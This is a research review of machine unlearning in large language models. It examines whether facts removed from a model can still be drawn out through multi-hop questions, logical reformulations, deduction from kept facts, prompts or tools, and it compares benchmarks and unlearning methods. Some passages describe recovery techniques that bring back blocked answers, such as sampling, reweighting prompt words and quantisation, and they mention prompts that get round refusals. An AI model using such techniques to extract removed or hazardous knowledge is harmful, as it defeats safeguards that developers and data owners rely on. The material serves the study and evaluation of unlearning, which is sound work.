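# Can unlearned knowledge be reached indirectly, through multi-step reasoning, other languages, code or tools?

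## What is unlearning, and what would count as getting the knowledge back?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data or facts. This report is about large language models, which pick up a great deal of factual knowledge by learning to predict text. That knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can't simply delete a fact, because the model has no row or file that contains it. The developer has to alter the weights, or add a system that blocks or changes the model's inputs or outputs, and then check whether the model still produces the fact.

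Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model directly for the fact it was trained to unlearn. If the model used to answer correctly and no longer does, the unlearning counts as a success. But the model may still produce the fact when someone asks in several steps, in another language or through code, or gives it a search engine. Whether that counts as getting the knowledge back depends on where the answer came from.

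### Why developers remove knowledge, and why they rarely retrain

The original motive for unlearning was privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have commonly read this "right to be forgotten" as also covering models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still debated. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them.

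Copyright owners object to the use of their work in training. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) give the example in *SoK* of The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Other knowledge is dangerous because it could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers mostly deal with this by training models to refuse, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer in principle, because a model without the knowledge can't reveal it, however cleverly someone prompts it.

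The clean way to do this is to remove the offending text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and because deletion requests keep arriving, a company would have to do it repeatedly even if it batched them. A cheaper variant splits the data into portions, trains a separate sub-model on each and retrains only the affected ones. However, the developer has to set it up before training begins, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider it rarely practical for modern language models.

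Besides the cost, finding the text is an obstacle, because a model may have learned one fact from a great many passages. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares tracking them all down to looking for a needle in a haystack. Outsiders working with an openly released model usually can't search for them at all, because its developer hasn't published the training data.

### Forget set, retain set and the model nobody can afford

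*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of multi-step questions, uses the example of a developer who wants a model to forget the novelist Stephen King. The forget set contains examples of what the model should forget, such as who wrote *The Shining* and who King's wife is. The retain set contains examples of what it should still know, such as who wrote *1984* and what the word "protagonist" means. A retain-only model, trained on everything except the forget set, is the standard for perfect removal.

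Ren and colleagues define the aim of unlearning in terms of the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible answer to a prompt. The unlearned model's probabilities, pᵤ, should be as close as possible to those of the retain-only model, p\*. Methods that guarantee a match are called exact unlearning, and all others are approximate. Under this definition, an unlearned model can still say "Stephen King", as long as it does so about as often as a model that never trained on the forget set.

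The retain-only model is usually too expensive to build, so developers adjust the weights they already have. Four methods appear often in the research on indirect questions.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next word more probable. Gradient ascent (GA) does the reverse on the forget set, raising the model's error there. Because the error has no upper limit, GA has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's general language ability along with its knowledge of the fact. Developers often add a second term to the training objective to preserve performance on the retain set.

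*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced negative preference optimization (NPO) as a fix for GA. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO uses only the worse answers, and treats every answer in the forget set as one. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant that the developer picks, the loss on each example is (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ). The gradient of this loss is GA's gradient multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). That factor starts at one and falls towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so NPO eases off where GA would keep lowering the answer's probability.

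Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading a prompt and answering it. RMU trains the model to steer its activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, while a penalty keeps its activations on harmless text close to what they were. It changes only a few neighbouring layers of the network.

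To unlearn with a task vector, the developer first trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, then subtracts the original model's weights from the copy's. The difference, called the task vector, approximates how learning that material changes the weights, so subtracting it from the original weights should undo the learning.

Ren and colleagues sort these methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. They class GA, NPO and task vectors as attempts at removal, and RMU as suppression, meaning that the model may still encode the material but the method is intended to control how the model uses it. Li and colleagues, however, present RMU as a way of removing hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues also warn that methods aimed at removal may in practice work like suppression, so a method's intended effect is weak evidence of whether it removes knowledge.

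### The test sets

Most of the experiments use one of four collections, and their make-up limits what anyone can conclude from them.

TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by the language model GPT-4. Researchers teach a model about the authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, researchers know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from, and they can make a retain-only model with little compute by teaching the same starting model about only the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

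RWKU, by contrast, uses 200 very famous real people, including King. Its 13,131 test items range from fill-in-the-blank sentences to prompts designed to trick the model into answering. It supplies only the name of the person to forget, with no forget or retain texts. This is closer to what a developer would face with a real request, but it also means that researchers have, in practice, no retain-only model to compare against.

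*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built with data owners in mind. One part uses BBC news articles from after August 2023. The other uses the Harry Potter books, with pages from a fan wiki as the material the model should retain. The benchmark tests for copied passages as well as answers to questions.

WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Li and colleagues left out sensitive information and asked about neighbouring knowledge instead, so a score measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. They also note that a model can score high and still lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps.

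### Three ways for an answer to return

In the King example, someone asks the unlearned model who wrote *The Shining*, and it replies that it does not know. They then ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and the model answers "Stephen King."

"Who wrote *The Shining*?" is a direct question because answering it takes one step, recalling the removed fact. The Jack Torrance version is a multi-hop question. To answer it, a model has to join two facts, that Torrance is the hero of *The Shining* and that King wrote *The Shining*. The novel is the bridge entity, the link between the two facts that does not appear in the question. A model that answers correctly may not have forgotten King, but the reply alone does not show this, because the model could have arrived at the name in any of three ways.

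The simplest explanation is residual knowledge, meaning that the link between the novel and its author is still in the weights and unlearning only stopped the direct question from reaching it. If so, the removal was incomplete by its own standard, because a retain-only model would have failed the same question about Torrance.

The model may also have worked the answer out from other facts, which is called reconstruction. For example, the retain set might mention in one passage that the novelist Tabitha King is married to the man who wrote *The Shining*, and in another that her husband's first name is Stephen. Only the two together answer the direct question. A model trained only on the retain set could combine them just as well. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument with a toy world of animals. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat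 that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if "tiger" is removed perfectly, the model can rebuild it from "cat", "big" and "striped", which it still needs for other purposes. Deleting those as well would also remove its knowledge of zebras. So no unlearning method can rule out reconstruction unless it also removes useful knowledge that nobody objected to.

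The remaining possibility is that the model got King's name from outside, through the user's prompt, a web search, a connected database or a stored memory of an earlier conversation. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning", and they point out that this too works on a model that never learned the material.

Real cases will often combine information from the user with knowledge the model kept. A user who describes a large striped cat to the tiger-less model has supplied a definition, and the model adds what it still knows. Bogen and colleagues describe a privacy version, in which a model never trained on a certain person's records but did train on those of similar people. Given that person's age group and address in a prompt, the model infers something about the person's health. The answer came from the user's details and other people's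 data, with nothing from the deleted records.

### What each route means for whoever wanted the knowledge gone

If someone asked for their data to be erased, residual knowledge means the unlearning failed, because the data is still in the model. Where a law demands removal of the training data itself, Bogen and colleagues think that methods without a guarantee of removal would probably not satisfy it. They also cite a less strict precedent. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain results out of its European search listings, without necessarily deleting the underlying records. By that standard, it might be enough to reliably stop a model from revealing a fact, even if the fact remains in the model.

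Reconstruction is a less clear case because it depends on what the person objected to. If they objected to a company using their data without consent, a guess that the model makes from other people's properly obtained data may not wrong them. If they objected to exposure, the guess does wrong them, and a false guess can hurt as much as a true one. California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile. If the model found the answer through a search, the remedy has to come from the search tool or whoever hosts the page, since further changes to the model's weights would achieve nothing.

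A copyright holder would care little whether a model knows who Jack Torrance is, because copyright protects expression, not facts. A model that names the author of *The Shining* infringes nothing, but one that recites a chapter might. Residual knowledge matters to the copyright holder when it consists of stored passages. Reconstruction matters because a model can produce something close to a protected work that was never in its training data. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only images under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's own holiday photographs.

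A copyright defendant might train a model without the plaintiff's work, show that it produces the same output, and plead independent creation, which US law accepts as a defence. Bogen and colleagues call this argument tempting but incorrect. Other copies or adaptations of the work may well remain in the data, and two training runs on identical data can give different outputs. If a user pastes a chapter of the work into the prompt, unlearning does not affect that copy.

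Hazardous knowledge does the same harm whether the model retained it or reconstructed it from other knowledge, but the developer's options differ. A better unlearning method can address residual knowledge but not reconstruction, which the developer can only prevent by removing more knowledge. That soon becomes absurd, because formulas for toxic molecules follow from a high-school chemistry course, as Bogen and colleagues observe, and few people want a model that knows no chemistry. For knowledge with legitimate uses, Li and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to vetted researchers.

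Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even if unlearning is exact, developers will have to filter content in prompts and tools, because these can supply the knowledge from outside the model. Sometimes the model will add little, since a user who can paste in a dangerous document already has it. But Bogen and colleagues raise the case of someone who only half understands the document they hold, and the model's explanation may give that person the help they were missing.

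## Do multi-step questions draw out answers that direct questions do not?

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) say in *Breaking Chains* that they were the first to test unlearning with multi-hop questions. In their example, Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his personal information from a model. Once the model has forgotten who runs Tesla, it should also be unable to say where Tesla's chief executive was born, because answering that question requires the removed fact.

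To test this, the researchers took facts and questions from MQuAKE, a collection of linked facts built by other researchers to study knowledge editing. In their main experiment, they unlearned 523 single facts, 5% of the total, in Meta's openly released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then asked two- to four-step questions, most of which depended on exactly one removed fact. They tried GA, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. Used alone, all three methods wrecked the model, so the informative results come from versions that also trained it on retained facts.

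After NPO with this extra training, the model's accuracy on direct questions about the removed facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions about them fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. The multi-hop drop was partly general damage, because accuracy on multi-hop questions about retained facts also fell, from 98.3% to 95.4%. Unlearning 10% of the facts lowered multi-hop accuracy further, to 79.6% on removed facts and 84.1% on retained facts.

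These percentages count a fact as known if the correct answer ranks first among the model's predictions. Choi and colleagues also let the models write their own answers and measured how much of the correct wording appeared. By that measure, Llama scored only 29.2 out of 100 on the multi-hop questions before any unlearning, and 29.1 after NPO. After NPO, Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller Microsoft model, ranked the correct answer first on more multi-hop questions (88.5%, up from 81.4%), but its score for written answers to them fell from 52.6 to 26.9. Its score for written answers to direct questions also fell by about half, from 80.4 to 39.3. So when Phi wrote its own answers, multi-hop questions drew out the removed facts no better than direct questions did.

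Choi and colleagues proposed a filter called MUNCH as a remedy. It splits a question into single steps, has the original model answer each one, and checks how improbable those answers are under the unlearned model. If any answer is too improbable, the system refuses to answer the question. Adding MUNCH to GA cut the multi-hop score on removed facts from 88.3% to 6.8%, but it also cut the score on retained facts from 93.0% to 80.5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights. The developer also has to keep a copy of the original model to run the filter.

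### Questions built from what the model knew

MQuAKE uses the same questions for every model, regardless of what the model originally knew. Shah and colleagues instead built questions from what the model under test knew. They asked the original model about Stephen King, broke its replies into short facts, such as that King wrote *The Shining*, and then asked about new names that came up, following fewer names at each step. For the famous people in RWKU, the resulting maps of linked facts had about 140 entries on average. Each path through a map gives a question. For example, the path from Jack Torrance through *The Shining* to King gives the two-hop question about Torrance.

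They then applied 12 unlearning methods. Nine came from using GA, DPO and NPO alone and with each of two ways of protecting the retain set. The other three were task vectors, in-context unlearning, and a method that subtracts the predictions of an assistant model trained on the forget set. In-context unlearning leaves the weights unchanged and instructs the model, in its prompt, to behave as if it no longer knew the person.

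The table gives accuracy before unlearning, the average over the 12 methods afterwards and, in brackets, the share of the original accuracy that survived.

| Model and test set | Direct | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RWKU | 98.6% → 20.1% (20%) | 97.2% → 27.0% (28%) | 84.1% → 33.9% (40%) |
| Phi-4-mini, RWKU | 94.1% → 23.1% (25%) | 92.6% → 30.3% (33%) | 78.4% → 37.3% (48%) |
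| Granite-3.2-8B, RWKU | 98.2% → 19.8% (20%) | 96.9% → 27.2% (28%) | 80.4% → 32.7% (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU | 92.8% → 20.6% (22%) | 86.3% → 26.8% (31%) | 78.6% → 33.7% (43%) |

The share matters because longer questions are harder even for an intact model. The original Llama failed about a sixth of the three-hop questions, so the raw averages understate how much more of the removed knowledge remained on those questions. On Llama with RWKU, accuracy rose with each added step for all 12 methods. Task vectors leaked the most, with accuracy rising from 28.3% on direct questions to 54.1% on three-hop ones, and the assistant-model method leaked the least, with accuracy rising from 11.2% to 28.1%.

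The ranking of the methods hardly changed, however, and correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from RWKU's own test items. A developer who relied on those older items would probably pick the same method but overestimate how much knowledge it had removed.

Each run unlearned only 1% of the available targets, which for RWKU means two people, and the results average three runs. Shah and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 100 paths for each kind of question, so the two-hop questions may end on different facts from the direct ones, and this may explain some of the gap.

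Replacing the names in the middle of the two-hop questions' reasoning chains with aliases raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 29.4%. The effect was small, but it appeared for every method, and the original model did about equally well with or without the aliases. Having the models work through the questions step by step left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 26.9%.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) makes a similar comparison using facts from Wikidata, a public database. It scores models on how much of the correct answer's wording they reproduce, without adjusting for their scores before unlearning. With that adjustment, Llama-3-8B kept 39% of its original score on direct questions and 67% on multi-hop ones after unlearning with NPO. The unadjusted results for Mistral-7B look mixed, mainly because the model was already poor at multi-hop questions before unlearning. With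 the adjustment, it kept 2% of its original score on direct questions and 53% on multi-hop ones after unlearning with GA. For both models, most of the eight unlearning methods left a larger share of the original score on multi-hop questions than on direct ones.

The exception was NEDS, the paper's own method, which combines NPO with training that preserves up to ten related facts around each removed one. Although NEDS trains only on direct questions, it brought both the direct and multi-hop scores to zero on Llama. Scores on unrelated facts fell from 0.728 to 0.698. Reversed questions, which gave the old answer and asked for the subject, still produced some of the correct wording. But the multi-hop result suggests that the leak is a weakness of particular methods, and that training on direct questions can sometimes stop it.

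### Do extra steps bypass the layers that unlearning changed?

A model processes each prompt through a series of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Shah and colleagues suspected that unlearning mostly disrupts the middle layers, where the model resolves direct questions, and that the model resolves multi-hop questions in other layers. To check, they used Patchscopes, a technique that copies the activations from one layer into a neutral prompt so that the model describes what they represent.

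When the original model was asked who wrote *The Shining*, Stephen King's name appeared in the middle layers. When it was asked who wrote the book with Jack Torrance, the novel's title appeared somewhere in layers 1 to 11 and King's name from layer 12 onwards. After unlearning, the model almost completely failed to resolve the direct question, but for the Torrance question the title still appeared first, followed by King's name.

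This is good evidence that King's name had survived inside that model. It is much weaker as an explanation for the general pattern, because it rests on a single example. The researchers picked that example because the direct question failed and the multi-hop one succeeded. They describe their analysis as qualitative and leave a quantitative one to others. They did not test whether intervening on the later layers would make the answer disappear.

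Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Hopping Too Late*, where they applied it to hundreds of questions in intact models. Their results support the order of events. They examined 379 two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model Shah and colleagues used, answered correctly. They could decode the bridge entity in 46% of these, first at layer 9 on average, and the final answer in 74%, first at layer 13 or 14. But those layers are in the middle of the model's 32, so if unlearning disrupts the middle layers, it's not obvious why it would miss an answer that forms there.

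Biran and colleagues also found a reason to expect the opposite effect, that an extra step should often make a fact harder to reach. They took two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts, and copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one. For up to 66% of these questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. The later layers had evidently lacked a fact that the earlier ones could supply.

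Two of Shah and colleagues' results also fit the explanation badly. In-context unlearning changes no weights, yet its leak grew from 14.7% on direct questions to 28.5% on three-hop ones. Perhaps the model fails to connect a question about Torrance with King, and the same could be true of models whose weights did change. The second result concerns step-by-step answers. Once a model has written "*The Shining*", only the direct question remains, and unlearning had mostly blocked that. Accuracy should then have dropped towards the 20% for direct questions, but it stayed at 27%.

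There is better evidence for a related idea in edited models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested models by changing a fact and asking two-step questions that depended on it. It checked whether the model's activations for the bridge entity resembled the new entity or the old one in the layers where the second step takes place. With three of the editing methods, models answered 36–45% of the questions correctly when the activations were closer to the new entity in most of those layers, and 14–24% otherwise. This pattern held on all three models. The same count on unlearned models would properly test Shah and colleagues' explanation.

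### Six logical forms

Nearly all of these questions are chains, in which the answer to one step becomes the subject of the next. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that people can combine facts in other ways, and that unlearning may withstand some of these combinations but not others. They had GPT-4o write questions in six logical forms from facts in MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. They tested six unlearning methods on three models (Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3).

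An intact Llama gets 82.9% of their direct MQuAKE questions right but only 65.8% of the multi-hop ones. They therefore measure forgetting relative to where each model started:

Forget Quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before unlearning)

A score of 100% means that the model no longer gets any question right, and 0% means that nothing has changed. A negative score means that the model does better after unlearning than before. Shah and colleagues' average scores for Llama on RWKU are roughly 80%, 72% and 60% for questions with one, two and three steps.

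The averages below cover all 18 pairings of a method with a model.

| Form of question | Example | Average Forget Quality | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which country was Louis Joseph a citizen of? | 44% | 6% to 80% |
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 43% | −16% to 83% |
| General rule applied to one case (modus ponens) | What does Harry Potter have to catch as a Quidditch Seeker? | 36% | −55% to 77% |
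| Reasoning back from something false (modus tollens) | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X does not. What follows? | 34% | −44% to 89% |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | If the Minister for Magic isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? | 39% | 5% to 81% |
| Another name for the same thing (Leibniz's law) | Where was Richard Bachman born? (Bachman is a pen name of Stephen King.) | 47% | 18% to 82% |
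| Shared feature (conjunctive composition) | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 53% | 11% to 88% |

Qian and colleagues do not label these results by dataset, but they must come from MQuAKE. Two of Llama's modus tollens scores differ by only 0.8 of a percentage point. The Harry Potter set has at most 100 questions of each form, so one answer there would change a score by at least a full point.

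On average, chains leaked barely more than direct questions. They leaked more in ten of the 18 pairings and less in eight, whereas Shah and colleagues found a steady rise. Across all six forms, multi-hop questions leaked more than direct ones in 62 of 108 comparisons, less in 45 and the same in one.

The result depends largely on which unlearning method is paired with which model. After NPO, Llama had a Forget Quality of 71.9% on direct questions and scored lower on every multi-hop form, down to 26.8% on modus tollens. After GA, the larger Qwen3 model scored only 17.6% on direct questions but 34.1% on chains and 55.5% on modus tollens, and no multi-hop form leaked more than the direct questions did.

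Answers to elimination questions were among the hardest to suppress for GA, NPO and task vectors. On Llama, two newer methods suppressed them easily. Prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) flattens the model's probabilities at the words that open a sensitive answer, and attention-shifting (AS) turns the model's attention away from important words in the forget set. But Llama's accuracy on modus ponens questions rose after unlearning with either method, giving scores of −26.0% and −54.8%. A developer who tested PALU only with elimination questions would think it had removed most of the knowledge, although its Forget Quality on direct questions was 21.0%.

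### Forgetting, robustness and reasoning ability

A model that no longer answers a question after unlearning may still be made to answer it. Qian and colleagues applied three known recovery methods to questions that unlearning had blocked: sampling several answers instead of taking the most probable one, giving more emphasis to certain words in the question, and storing the weights at lower precision. They define robustness as the share of blocked answers that stay blocked under the most successful method. Recovery worked better on multi-hop than on direct questions in 40 of 54 comparisons. The sampling test exaggerates this somewhat, because it counts one correct answer in five attempts as a success, which helps most with questions that have few possible answers.

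They also measured reasoning ability, as the share of its original score that a model kept on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. No method did well on forgetting, robustness and reasoning ability together. On MQuAKE, Llama kept 99.2% of its Big-Bench Hard score after RMU, but its Forget Quality on direct questions was only 22.0%, and up to 76.3% of the blocked answers came back.

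Qian and colleagues give PALU as the example at the other extreme. They report that it achieves 93.0% Forget Quality and 87.1% robustness but loses half the model's reasoning ability. The robustness figure agrees with their detailed results, where the best recovery method restored 12.9% of the answers, but the 93.0% does not. PALU's detailed scores on Llama are 21.0% for direct questions and at most 80.6% for any other form. If those are right, PALU halved the model's reasoning ability and still removed little of what people would ask for directly. The general finding would still hold, because PALU would fail on two of the three counts, but PALU would no longer be an example of thorough forgetting that badly damages reasoning.

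### Guessing, and asking for a consequence

The answer to the Torrance question, King's name, is the removed fact itself. For Louis Joseph, the removed fact is that he was a citizen of France, and the question about his continent asks for a consequence of that fact. A correct answer there is much weaker evidence that the model still knows the fact, because there are few continents and a French-sounding name narrows them down.

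In one example, Choi and colleagues asked for the continent of the country that the French rugby club Castres Olympique comes from. Before any unlearning, the model wrongly placed the club in the United Kingdom but still correctly answered Europe.

Guessing like this also distorts Forget Quality. Suppose the answer to a third of the questions in a set is "Europe", and a model that has forgotten everything always replies "Europe". It gets 33% right. If the original model got 66% right, Forget Quality is 50%, which looks like a half-finished removal. A retain-only model would make the same lucky guesses, so its score would show how much they contribute, but neither Shah and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues compared their results with one. They could have done so with little effort for the invented authors in TOFU. Even there, some answers can be guessed. One author, Hina Ameen, was born in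 Karachi, and a model that had never been trained on her might well guess a Pakistani city.

Some of the logical forms need even less knowledge. The modus tollens example states the rule and the exception, so anyone can conclude that X is not a student of Dumbledore without having heard of him. An elimination question becomes easy once the person asking has ruled out all but one candidate. The modus ponens example states that Harry is a Seeker, so a model only has to know what Seekers do. When accuracy on such questions rises after unlearning, the model can hardly have gained knowledge of the removed facts. Unlearning may have changed how readily the model follows the logic of a question, or how it phrases its replies.

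Even a question that asks for the removed fact may need fewer steps than it seems to. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in one earlier test set were prone to shortcuts. A model might link the first name in the question straight to the answer because the two often appear together in its training data, or it might give the most common answer to that kind of question. Their stricter set leaves out questions that lead from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, because the novel and the creator are too closely associated. The Torrance question has the same weakness, since many web pages mention Torrance and King together and a model could have learned that link without going through *The Shining*.

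King's name is residual knowledge either way, but if the model took the shortcut, the developer may have left a second direct fact out of the forget set. In that case the remedy is a more complete forget set, and the problem has nothing to do with reasoning.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because intact models often fail to combine facts they know. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on questions without shortcuts and did not let them write out the intermediate step. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes an experiment with 100,000 individuals. The model could separately name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for people in a held-out group it nearly always failed when one question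 required both facts. An unlearned model's failure on a multi-hop question is therefore evidence of removal only if the original model could answer the same question.

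## Can a removed fact be deduced from the facts that were kept?

A model that fails a multi-hop question may still give each of the facts needed to answer it, and the user can then combine them. Suppose Camila Flores wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is her child, and after unlearning it no longer answers questions about her children. If it still answers that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can infer that Wyatt is her child.

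In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use these invented people to argue for a stricter goal, which they call deep unlearning: nobody should be able to deduce the removed fact from what the model retains. Matching the retain-only model is not enough, because that model might contain the facts about both Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father. A developer who wants deep unlearning therefore has to remove some facts that nobody asked to have removed.

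### Facts, rules and minimal sets

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, made up of a person or thing, a relation, and another person or thing. The triple (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. A rule states which triples together imply another one, for example:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

Substituting Camila for X, Wyatt for Y and Xavier for Z gives the deduction above. The definition treats every rule as exact, although this one can fail in real families, for example if Camila is Wyatt's stepmother.

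Let K be the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, and R the set of deduction rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them by applying the rules any number of times. Unlearning removes a set of facts U, leaving K \ U. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R). Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial if the method removes k but k can still be deduced from the remaining facts.

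A developer could satisfy this definition by removing everything the model knows. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing all the facts in this set blocks every deduction of the target, but restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again.

There is often more than one such set. Suppose a model knows ten facts. Four of them concern Camila's family, and the other six have nothing to do with her:

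- child: Camila's child is Wyatt (the target)
- mother: Wyatt's mother is Camila
- husband: Camila's husband is Xavier
- father: Wyatt's father is Xavier

The child fact can be deduced from the husband and father facts together. It can also be deduced from the mother fact alone, because if Y's mother is X, then X's child is Y. The developer therefore has to remove the child fact, the mother fact, and either the husband fact or the father fact. The minimal sets are {child, mother, husband} and {child, mother, father}.

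Recall measures how much of a minimal set U\* a method has removed. Where there are several minimal sets, it uses the one that the method covered best:

Recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U\*| ÷ |U\*| over all minimal sets U\*

The vertical bars count facts, and U ∩ U\* contains the facts that are in both sets. Accuracy measures what the model still knows outside that best-covered set:

Accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| ÷ |K \ U\*|

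Suppose a method removes the child fact and the father fact, and accidentally removes one of the six unrelated facts. It has removed two of the three facts in {child, mother, father} and one of the three in {child, mother, husband}. Recall uses the set with the larger share removed, so it is 2/3. Seven facts lie outside that first set, and the model has lost one of them, so accuracy is 6/7, or 86%.

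A recall of 2/3 gives no protection here, even partial, because the target can still be deduced using the mother fact. The same holds for any recall below 1, because blocking the deduction requires removing a complete minimal set, which would make recall 1.

### The cost of removing one fact from 700

To measure this, Wu and colleagues needed to know exactly which facts imply which. Databases of real facts were too incomplete. For example, one listed country A as a neighbour of country B, but not B as a neighbour of A. It is also hard to tell whether a model knows a real fact, because its answer can depend on how the question is worded.

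They therefore built EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 invented people across four generations. It contains 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They taught these facts to four models, then tried to remove each of 55 family relations separately.

They tested GA, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, each at several strengths, because stronger settings remove more supporting facts but also do more damage. Who's Harry Potter trains a copy of the model further on the target, then lowers the probability of the words that this extra training made more likely. The table gives the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

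| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vectors | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Even in the best case, GA on Llama 2, removing one fact made the model lose 23% of the other facts, or about 160. When Wu and colleagues instead required accuracy to stay at 80% or more, GA's average recall on the two Llama models was about 0.75. Both thresholds are lenient, because only a recall of 1 blocks the deduction.

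GA could remove the target alone without a significant loss of accuracy, so the loss came from pushing GA until it also removed the supporting facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On the Llama models, GA kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relations. The Llama models also did better than the two small ones with every method except Who's Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models better capture how facts are connected. But the models also differ in training data, so size may not be the reason.

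The paper prints ten rules for deducing a "child" fact. Two of them, read literally, make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law a child, and the rule used in the Camila example is missing from the list. These may be misprints, but if the experiment used the rules as printed, the closure contained some false relations.

A bigger limitation is that each method was trained only on the target, not on the facts that supported it, so any supporting facts it removed were removed only as a side effect. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary unlearning does not single out supporting facts on its own, but it didn't test how well a method would work if the developer first identified which facts to remove. Identifying them can be a lot of work. For more than half of the facts in EDU-RELAT, a search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove, and blocking every deduction of a single target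 can mean removing more than ten facts.

### When the clues only make a fact likely

Few facts outside invented families follow from others by strict rules. A model may have forgotten who runs a company but still know that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use this example to argue that a test of unlearning should also count such clues. Instead of rules, their test uses an estimate of how confident the model is in each related fact and a second model that judges whether those facts together are enough to infer the removed one.

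They selected 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia, that each of two models knew, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After unlearning, they started from the subject of each target fact and asked the model about possible links to nearby entries in the database, allowing only "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" as answers. They kept a link if the model chose "Yes" with an entropy of at most one bit. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the model is certain and one bit when the probabilities are split evenly between "Yes" and one other answer.

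These probabilities are only useful if they match how often the model is right. Llama's were off by 47.5 percentage points on average, because it was far less confident than its accuracy justified. A standard correction reduced the gap to 3.1 points. The researchers then followed the links from one end of the target fact for up to three steps and kept only the paths that reached the other end. OpenAI's o4-mini, instructed to use no outside knowledge, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining facts supported the target.

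One fact targeted for unlearning was that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.59 to 1.48 bits, so it would count as removed in a direct test. But the model's confidence remained fairly high that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Together, these two facts are good evidence that Bridgewater is in Somerset County, but they don't prove it, because neighbouring towns can be in different counties.

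To score a method, Wei and colleagues take the average fall in the judge's rating:

Unlearning Effectiveness Score = average of (rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before

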